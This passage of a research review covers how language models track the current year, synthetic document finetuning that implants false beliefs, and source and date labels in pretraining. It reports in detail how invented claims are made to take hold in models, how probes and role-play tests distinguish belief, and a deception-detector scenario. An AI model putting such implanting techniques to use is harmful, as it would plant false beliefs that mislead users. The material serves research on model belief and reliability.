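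### Tracing the two years inside the model

OLMo2-7B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked whether one weighted sum of those numbers, a one-dimensional subspace, could carry the information that determines the tense.

To test a candidate weighted sum, the researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2050, there". They copy the sum's value from the 2050 run into the 1960 run, leaving everything else about 1960 in place. If the model then rates "will" as more likely than "was", the sum controls the tense. A training procedure searched for the best weights on about 20,000 pairs of years between 1000 and 4000, and the researchers tested the result on about 1,000 other pairs.

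They found such a sum on the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. A randomly chosen sum succeeded in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years call for the same tense anyway. The same search in an untrained network succeeded in none. Values copied from phrases such as "In summary there" usually did not change the tense. Values copied from arithmetic problems containing numbers such as 1789 changed it over 90% of the time in several early layers but lost their effect in later ones. The early layers apparently respond to anything that looks like a year, and the later layers only to numbers used as dates.

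The experiment on the declarative year was cruder. It switched off one component of the model at a single token, across five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of "202", the token that begins every year of the 2020s. When the same technique was applied to tense, the year's own tokens mattered in the early layers and the final token mattered in the late ones. For the declarative year, the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording of the prompt, as between "Current year:" and "What is the date today?". The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time.

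The researchers conclude that no consistent mechanism produces the declarative year. This negative result is less firm than the positive one about tense, because they did not search for a weighted sum behind the declarative year. Some difference was also inevitable, because "What is the current year?" doesn't contain a year for the model to look up, as "In 1960 there" does.

### Attempts to change the year

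Developers most commonly give an assistant the date in the system prompt, the text they place before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned OLMo2-1B on conversations that began with "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7%. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt. In a version without this finetuning, the declarative year matched in 50.7% of cases and the associative year in 1.4%.

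They also tried the year-shifted finetuning and two methods of weight editing, which change selected parameters directly. One edit rewrites a single fact, "The current year is". The other rewrites the links between many years and their tenses, using sentences that begin with phrases like "In 2010 she", so that the test phrase itself is new to the model. The associative year under each method was:

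| Target year | System prompt | Year-shifted finetuning | Editing the stated year | Editing the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

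No method reliably moved both years. The first three moved the declarative year to within a year of every target in the table. Editing the tenses moved the associative year to within six years of every target but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023.

Year-shifted finetuning did better than that summary implies, but only for later years. The associative year moved forward for 2029, 2041 and 2058. The researchers also count 2017 as a near hit because the model gave 2020, but it gave the same answer for 1988, 2005 and 2008, so it probably did not move at all. The difference makes sense if the tense a model uses for a year depends on how much text supports that tense. To treat 1988 as the present, a model has to switch to "will" for three decades that its training text describes with "was", while treating 2041 as the present means switching to "was" for years that the text seldom mentions.

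The researchers connect this resistance with *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models arrange words for times. In simple models that learn only which words appear near each other, the months form a circle and the years a smooth curve. The circle largely survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence containing two different months. They prove that this happens when many other words vary with the same underlying quantity, as words like "snow" vary with the season. The link between a year and its tense could likewise be supported by many other words, and one line in a system prompt would not remove that support. This is only an analogy, since Karkada and colleagues removed training text and did not try to override it with a prompt.

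The same system-prompt test on larger and newer models gives a less uniform picture. The percentages are exact matches over the same 351 target years:

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

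Prompting failed for the two smaller Qwen models in the table, but it moved Qwen3.5 27B to the exact target in more than half of the cases, and it moved the associative year of Gemma 3 4B more often than the declarative one. These two exceptions don't fit Van Adrichem and colleagues' description of a general failure of prompting. Size alone doesn't predict the result, as the two larger Gemma models show. The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the associative year would follow the prompt more closely in the leading commercial models.

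### What a stated date does not settle

A model that reads today's date in its system prompt can usually repeat it, but the experiments don't show that the rest of its writing will be consistent with that date. If its training data end in 2024 and the prompt gives the year as 2026, it may still put a high probability on "will" after "In 2025 there". That would put one sentence in the wrong tense, and it could also lead the model to describe a finished election as upcoming. The study measured only the next word, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a full answer.

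Some of the mismatch may be reasonable. The system prompt gives the date of the conversation, but an unsourced half-sentence could come from a page written at any time. Training rewards a model for guessing a page's date from its wording, and a model that does so here need not use the conversation's date. The tense test cannot distinguish this from a failure to register the conversation's date.

It also reveals little about which events a model treats as having happened. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with events, in prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". A model that worked out the event's date and compared it with its own present should have switched to the future tense for the 2026 Games. The OLMo 2 models they tested preferred the past tense for both nearby and future events. The wording may partly explain this, because "During the" followed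 by a named event usually introduces a report.

Their test of recurring facts avoids this problem. It covers 18 facts, such as the most recent Olympic host, Nobel laureate and British prime minister, each asked about in three wordings. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was current at the end of their data only 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and an invented one 15% of the time. After supervised finetuning, the share of current answers rose to 25%, and the models declined to answer 54% of the questions. The same base models switch from past to future within a year of their cutoff, so a model can have an accurate associative year and still give an answer that is years out of date.

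Facts tied to a year also seem to depend on a different mechanism from tense. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid or Juventus depending on the year. In four open models, they copied the internal state at the person's name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, and the answer shifted towards the first year's club. A general signal for the year, averaged from other people and organisations, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of what the year changed was specific to the person, so a single adjustment like the one that controls tense would probably not update a model's dated facts. The comparison with the tense experiments is indirect, because this study used different models and only facts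 that they already answered correctly.

Models are also much less reliable about dates than the clean change in tense would suggest. *Language Models Struggle to Achieve a Consistent Temporal Representation of Facts* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) paired 2,003 popular facts with correct and incorrect dates. The best of 18 models consistently preferred the correct dates for only 6% of the facts.

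Finetuning can change which year a model's factual answers reflect, at least over short spans of time. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022. Its answers for those years improved more than they did when a prompt named the year, though the finetuned model received no date with the question. Its answers were better for 2021 than for 2022, perhaps because the training data do not cover all of 2022.

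Which year a model appears to treat as the present depends on how it is measured. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, from 1525 to 2524. People tend to distinguish best between years close to their own, so the researchers looked for the period where each model rated neighbouring years least alike. It was around 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B, but around 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B switches from past to future at 2022.

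## Training on invented reports

Researchers can test whether a model treats reports as fact by training it on reports of invented events. Nothing else in the corpus describes these events, so if the model later presents one as fact, the added documents are the likely reason. Researchers developed this kind of training mainly to study how a model behaves when it has false information about its situation. The results are also relevant to forecasts, because a forecast that turned out wrong describes an event that never happened.

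### Building a world in which the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried it on 24 false claims. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained assistant, on one claim at a time.

One invented claim is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which this is true, including background, supporting reasoning and consequences. Without those details, the generated documents could contradict one another. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the year might have a different length in one document and its usual length in another.

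A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full and revises them once. This process produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs around $80 per claim.

The researchers put a short tag in front of every invented document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 to the training set. They finetune the model to predict each next token, as in pretraining, but leave the tag out of the loss. The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy.

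The 24 claims fall into four groups, according to how much the model's earlier training contradicts them:

| Group | Example of a false claim | What earlier training text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing on the event |
| Event before the end of the data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
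| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

### Three tests of belief

A model that only repeats a claim when asked about it has learned very little. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether models also use a claim in other contexts, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally the way they represent true claims.

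In the first test, which they call generality, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentions the false claim, but all the answers depend on it. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The finetuned models usually answered in line with the false claim, and the model trained on the gravity claim even adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find distant planets. Models trained on the egregious claims followed them less often in practical tasks such as writing code.

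A well-written system prompt did about as well on generality, but prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Finetuned models mostly kept to the claim, except for some of the egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

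In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect on how often the model endorsed the false claims. Once it had begun reasoning on one side, the model switched to the other in at most 10% of cases. Across several open model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were no more resistant to the false claims than smaller ones.

The test of internal representation uses a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model. It computes

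P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of numbers that one layer produces at the last token of a statement, *w* and *b* are fitted on statements known to be true or false, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probes fitted on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probes on implanted claims too, always leaving out the one under test. These probes picked out most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a probe's success suggests that the model still "knows" the claim is false, while its failure suggests genuine belief. Slocum and colleagues are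 more cautious about interpreting success, because a probe could detect some other quirk of the generated documents, which contain far more words such as "surprising" than ordinary web text. One of the probes also relied partly on internal features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions.

The results for events after the training data are the closest to the case of a forecast, but they need the most care. For these claims the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted versions in which the events had not happened. The original model already tended to agree with those versions, so its agreement after finetuning proves little. However, its earlier agreement shows that, without reports of a surprising event, the model tended to answer as if nothing unexpected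 had happened.

The finetuned model also often declined to answer because, it said, the event fell after its knowledge cutoff. It did this in about a fifth of its answers to open questions about these events, even after training on 40,000 documents about the event in question, compared with about half for the original model. A model can therefore keep stating its old cutoff after being trained on documents about later events. The scores exclude these refusals.

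Training on an invented claim can also affect a model's answers on related subjects with little effect on its wider behaviour. *learning new facts can change llm behaviour* describes the same method applied to an invented scientific finding, dated 2027, that language models are moral persons in a functional sense. The model readily accepted the finding, but its behaviour in other contexts changed little.

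### Which documents persuade a model

To find out why the method works, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the invented world in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]" where a name should be. They had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim directly each led to large improvements. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

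Models adopted the claims about equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the effect on some tests. Every source in these documents supports the same claim, so training gives the model no reason to prefer one source to another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models learn to weigh sources by reliability when doing so is useful.

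The researchers also varied how many different prompts produced the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of one description, the model still answered direct questions in line with the claim, but a varied set worked much better on indirect questions about consequences and estimates.

The number of documents and the plausibility of the claim partly compensate for each other. The model usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and the egregious claims needed more. The probability that the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before this training predicted how well the training would work. On most tests, it explained close to 60% of the variation between claims.

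Warnings inside the documents had surprisingly little effect. In one run, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still strengthened the false claims.

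This result is the most troubling one for forecasts, which use words such as "expected" and "may" to mark their claims as predictions. If a model can learn a claim despite a notice that the claim is false, it might also learn a predicted outcome without retaining that it was a prediction. The experiments didn't test forecasts, though, and the two cases differ. The notice appears once, at the top of a page that then asserts the claim in every sentence, while a careful forecast repeats its hedges where it mentions the outcome.

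### Learning what fiction says

Another experiment adds fictional documents to a mostly real training mixture. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and outline the people and places in each. GPT-4o then wrote documents about each event in five styles: news, social media, encyclopaedia, corporate and blog. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without seeing the text.

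They trained base models on batches in which about 5% of the samples were fictional documents and the rest ordinary web text. The models never trained on the questions. In the most useful version of the experiment, the fictional part covered only two thirds of the events, so the researchers could compare questions about those events with questions about the other third. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with four choices was:

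| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Training on reports of an event helped, but training on reports of other invented events helped almost as much. Training on web text alone did not produce this improvement. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate learning individual facts from learning general patterns, such as what sort of name tends to be the right answer in this collection.

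Flawed questions account for part of the gain. Almost a third of the questions included "Western and Eastern" as a choice, including many where it made no sense. In about a quarter of the questions on trained events that the model newly answered correctly, it had initially preferred that phrase. The share was slightly higher for events left out of training.

The form of the documents also changed the result. Training on the structured outlines, which list the invented facts plainly, led to the smallest improvement, although the model memorised most of them. Varied documents did better, and leaving out all news articles or all blog posts made little difference as long as the other styles remained. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety helps a model use a claim outside its original wording. However, the comparison doesn't isolate style, because there were far fewer outlines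 than documents, so the model saw each outline many more times.

Even a clean gain in multiple-choice accuracy on these questions would show only that a model had learned what the documents say, not whether it took them as fact. A reader who knows that a novel is fiction can answer questions about its plot just as accurately as one who thinks the events took place.

### Telling real things from invented ones

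Training a model on documents about one false claim might also make it worse at judging what is real in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about a single false fact, and then asked every copy about a set of real and fictional things.

The test gives the model text such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and reads off the probabilities of the next word. For each thing *e*, it computes

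*p*(*e*) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The researchers averaged this over several wordings, then subtracted the average for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real things of the same types. This difference, the separation, is 1 if the model distinguishes the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't distinguish them at all. They ran the test once with famous fictions, such as Hogwarts (paired with Eton College), and again with newly invented names, such as the mineral orrenite (paired with olivine).

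The tests also included, alongside the 25 copies, one model trained on documents about roughly a thousand false facts. During training, a tag in the prompt before each document contained the relevant fact, so the model could learn to rely on a claim only when it appeared in the tag.

| Fictional things | Model | Separation | *p*, real things | *p*, fictional things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
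| Famous | One false fact each | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.063 |
| Famous | Facts in a tag | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.009 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Newly invented | One false fact each | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Newly invented | Facts in a tag | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |

All the models still recognised real things, but after training on a single false fact, the copies more readily accepted unfamiliar names as real. They put the chance that a newly invented thing was real at about one in three, up from less than one in a hundred. Their scores on three standard tests of general ability did not fall, so such tests would not have revealed the problem.

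The model trained with the tag did better, perhaps because it had learned to associate the false claims with the tag, which was absent during this test. But its training also included documents about true facts and ordinary instructions, and either could explain the better result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tag's effect.

The original model's high score shows that ordinary training, which includes a lot of fiction, can make a model very good at this task. The model may be relying largely on familiarity, since olivine appears many times in its training text and orrenite never does. If it treats unfamiliar names as fictional, it would also mistake a real company founded after the training data ends for a fictional one. The test contains no such cases, so this remains a guess.

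### What "belief" can mean here

Researchers use "belief" in these experiments as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, sometimes supported by evidence from inside the model. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues also require the behaviour to extend to related subjects and persist when challenged. Neither definition requires the model to experience being convinced.

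One objection is that a model might be role-playing, continuing a scene set by its training documents and prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test that casts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. The model wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of posture and tone of voice. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

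Another of their prompts told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was then hard to convince otherwise, but telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues infer that some prompts change what a model believes while others make it play a role, and that the difference may depend on how plausible the prompt is. A contradiction between two conversations is therefore weaker evidence that a model is saying something it believes to be false.

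Slocum and colleagues tested the objection by telling a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave the expected answers to ordinary questions but did poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas finetuned models usually kept endorsing the claim. They also trained a model on conversations that began with a statement that certain claims were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. The model learned to pretend, and it stopped endorsing the claims once they removed the instruction. Putting the same instruction in front of ordinary documents weakened the effect of training on them but didn't prevent it completely.

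Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked inside the model for the difference between playing a role and holding a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, then scored claims that the person would have accepted but that are false today. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, finetuning on 300 answers in character raised the score by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims in 14% of challenges. A longer procedure, which trained the model on the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised the score by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62%. The difference between a role and a belief is therefore one of degree, and it depends partly on the kind of training.

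Probes alone cannot show whether a model treats a claim as true. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could fool an ordinary truth probe, even though the model then gave up the claim under pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes might instead track how likely a statement is to appear in text, a serious possibility for systems trained to predict text. Evidence from a different method supports the view that finetuning removes an internal mark of falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger translated Qwen3-8B's internal numbers into the words they point towards and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". False claims in the prompt produced many more of these words than true ones. After the model was finetuned on a false claim, the count for that claim fell almost to zero, but it stayed high for false claims that the model had not trained on.

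Models can also play along with a claim without being prompted to. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training on documents that describe Qwen3 as believing a claim and describe the claim as false. The model then adopted harmless claims to a moderate degree and harmful ones much less. It had learned something about how a model with its name behaves, and partly behaved that way. The same information in a prompt had no effect. A model acting as if a claim were true therefore doesn't prove that training made the claim look true. This explanation fits the cake documents less well, since they describe baking and not the model.

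For a question such as who won an election, the behavioural meaning of belief is usually enough. If the assistant names the wrong winner, uses that name in further reasoning and defends it when challenged, it misleads the user whether or not it also holds some inner conviction.

### From invented reports to real forecasts

All of these results come from finetuning pretrained models on concentrated, mostly consistent documents. Forecasts in a web corpus are scattered among trillions of tokens and contradict each other. The experiments show that text alone can make a model treat an invented event as real, but they do not show how often forecasts have this effect in ordinary pretraining.

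The difference in concentration is very large. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, which made up half of the training documents. Spread through the 3.9 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's first stage, they would account for about 0.0005%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the same figure when they ask, without answering, whether their fictional documents would have any observable effect in full pretraining. The number of documents is less of an obstacle, since a national election can easily attract more than 10,000 pages of forecasts.

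The finetuning experiments give reasons both to expect and to doubt that a model would learn forecasts as fact. Forecasts disagree about the outcome and seldom state it as a fact, so they lack the two features that most helped false claims take hold. But they usually describe plausible events, and those near the end of a corpus may have no reports to contradict them. False claims took hold most easily under these conditions. A set of forecasts that nearly all predict the same winner would most resemble the experiments.

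A search found no controlled pretraining study that varies the share of forecast text. The closest is an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented claims during pretraining but stated them all as fact. Researchers could test the effect of forecast text directly by inventing several hundred elections and writing forecasts and reports about them. They would then pretrain the same small model several times, changing only the ratio of forecasts to reports, and ask each version who won. Some elections should have forecasts but no report, so that the right answer for those is that the result is unknown.

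## Labelling documents with their source and date

When Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on invented claims, apparent credibility made little difference, but all the sources in their documents agreed, so telling them apart would not have helped a model. On the web, some sources are right more often than others. A model could learn this from the text alone if other documents confirm or contradict a source's claims. A developer could also help by labelling each document with its source and the date it was written.

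### Learning which tag to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to prefer one source when nothing in the source's name suggests it is better. They finetuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom appeared only under an alias of random characters.

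The training data included questions and answers that gave facts about an alias, a random string such as xyz, for example that xyz was a queen. It also included definitions that stated whom an alias stood for, such as Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The reliable tag always came before definitions that agreed with the questions and answers, and the unreliable tag always came before definitions that contradicted them. For example, an alias might be defined as Socrates when the questions and answers said the person had lived in Britain. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could connect them only through what it had stored in its parameters.

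In a second stage of finetuning, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. These were all correct, whichever tag they had, and there were no questions that could reward the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to reproduce both sets of definitions equally well, but it later answered more questions correctly about aliases defined under the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second.

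The paper describes the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 runs with different random tags. The gap was larger when models were asked directly for the name behind an alias. Among Pythia models, the gap first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

The gap also depended on how well the tag predicted correctness. When each tag came before correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on the evidence about individual aliases. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag.

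One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. The model named the person behind the alias more often after training on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers cannot explain this, and when they combined the two training stages, the reliable tag led to more correct names than the new one.

The second stage resembles the end of a training corpus, where no reports yet confirm or contradict the forecasts. Phrases such as "is expected to" could work like the unreliable tag if earlier forecasts containing them had often proved wrong. But many forecasts come true, especially for scheduled events with a clear favourite, so the model might learn to trust statements containing these phrases only slightly less. Nobody has tested this on real text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their use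 of artificial data as a limitation.

### Possible explanations

One proposed explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of parameter changes that would make a training example more probable. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition under the reliable tag also improves its answers about that alias. To check, the researchers computed

alignment = average of cos(gradient of definition, gradient of question)

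which is 1 when the two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Even before the second stage, the alignment was higher for new definitions under the reliable tag. Larger training batches weakened the preference for that tag, as this explanation predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the test is inconclusive.

Alternatively, the model might store the two kinds of definition in different places and learn to retrieve from only one of them. Probes could not detect which tag had introduced an alias, so the model is unlikely to check the tag when it answers. It could still retrieve one kind of definition more easily.

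On a simpler reading, the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result in similar terms, as the model inferring which source is reliable from facts that the source's reliability would explain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading useful but point out that it would not have predicted the result, since nothing in the second stage rewards the model for applying what the tags mean.

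### Addresses as labels in pretraining

In metadata conditioning, developers place a source label before each document during pretraining. For web pages, the address can serve as a ready-made label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They left this line out of the loss, so the model learned to use the address without learning to predict it. They removed the labels for the last 10% of training, because a model trained only with labels did worse on text without them.

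A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained the ordinary way needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The labels still helped when the researchers converted the addresses into meaningless codes, so they conclude that the labels mainly show the model which documents belong together.

Other kinds of label have produced mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that full addresses helped, while coarse labels for quality or topic did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tried finer labels in the same setting. The scores below are averages over nine tests, with five worked examples in each prompt:

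| Label before each document | Score | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Full address | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% | No gain |
| Quality, in steps of a tenth | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | No gain |
| Topic and format, described freely by a model | 47.3% | 80 billion |

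The differences in score are about one percentage point or less, even though the savings in data look large. Combining addresses with fine-grained quality labels gave no lasting advantage over using either alone. The earlier of these two studies did not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because it used different data and tests.

Developers of large models have adopted document labelling. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters, reports pretraining with labels for content type, language, domain and source.

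### What labels can cost on short prompts

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found almost no benefit from addresses when the prompt contained no worked examples. A possible reason comes from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They pretrained small models on strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible sets at each level. A label could show which set applied at some or all of the levels.

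Half the training strings had labels and half had blanks in their place. At test time, the models received only blanks and the beginning of a string, and had to complete it. The table gives the share of completed strings that followed the rules:

| Levels revealed in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
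| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on prompts of only five tokens, but did as well or nearly as well as the others on longer prompts. Probes showed the same pattern: after a short prompt, they could not recover the grammar from models trained with three or five levels of labels.

A text's date and type are hidden in much the same way as the grammar in this experiment. Without labels, a model has to infer them from the wording. Labels often let it read them directly, so it gets less practice at inferring them. If date labels had the same effect in a real model, they could make it worse at judging which period a short question like "Who won the election?" refers to, since the question supplies only a few tokens. This extrapolates a long way from artificial grammars, and an assistant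 usually also has a system prompt. But mixing in unlabelled documents does not necessarily prevent the problem, because it occurred in this experiment even though half the strings had no labels.

### Learning faster is different from discounting claims

All these pretraining studies measure how efficiently a model learns, mostly by its scores on general tests. They do not test whether the model gives less weight to a false claim from an unreliable site. A web address can help a model predict text simply because it indicates the subject and style of the page.

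The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who put different web addresses in front of test questions. On a test of everyday knowledge, their model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model had evidently learned that some addresses go with better answers. This doesn't show how it would treat a false claim from 4chan if a user asked about it without giving an address. To find out, researchers could add the same invented claims to the training data under different addresses, then ask the model about them without giving an address.

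A model might also recognise that a source is unreliable and still follow it. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the benchmark Learn2Discern separates two failures, misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested the second by giving two models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and stated accuracy. With four options, the answer of a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and the answer of one that is never right can be ruled out. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer at both accuracy levels.

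*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, likewise found that models struggle to ignore untrustworthy sources. It suggests that models trained with source labels might do better, but only small models of that kind existed at the time. Those results come from prompting, so a model may still learn less from an unreliable source during pretraining. The results do show that a reliability label is not enough unless the model also learns how to use it.

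### A year before every text

Researchers tried date labels before this work on addresses. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* tests a way to reduce what it calls averaging, in which a model that has read both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", without dates, may have little confidence in either. The researchers continued training T5, an earlier Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. For comparison, they trained one model on the same news without the prefix and nine models on one year each.

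They then removed names from sentences whose correct completion changes over time and scored how well the models filled the gaps:

| Training | Parameters | Facts for 2010–18 | Facts for 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for overlapping words. The prefix raised scores only slightly, and it did not help the smallest model tested. Its effect is clearer in individual answers. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, the model without dates answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, and the model with the prefix answered David Cameron.

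For 2019 and 2020, the prefix helped only with facts that had stayed the same. None of the models could predict the ones that changed. Confidence fell faster in the model with the prefix as the year moved into the future, particularly for facts that had changed before. Other researchers have since proposed using such labels to obtain real predictions.

A year label can separate last year's facts from this year's, which is what the experiment measured, but it is too coarse to separate many forecasts from reports. A prediction in October and the result in November would both get "year: 2014".

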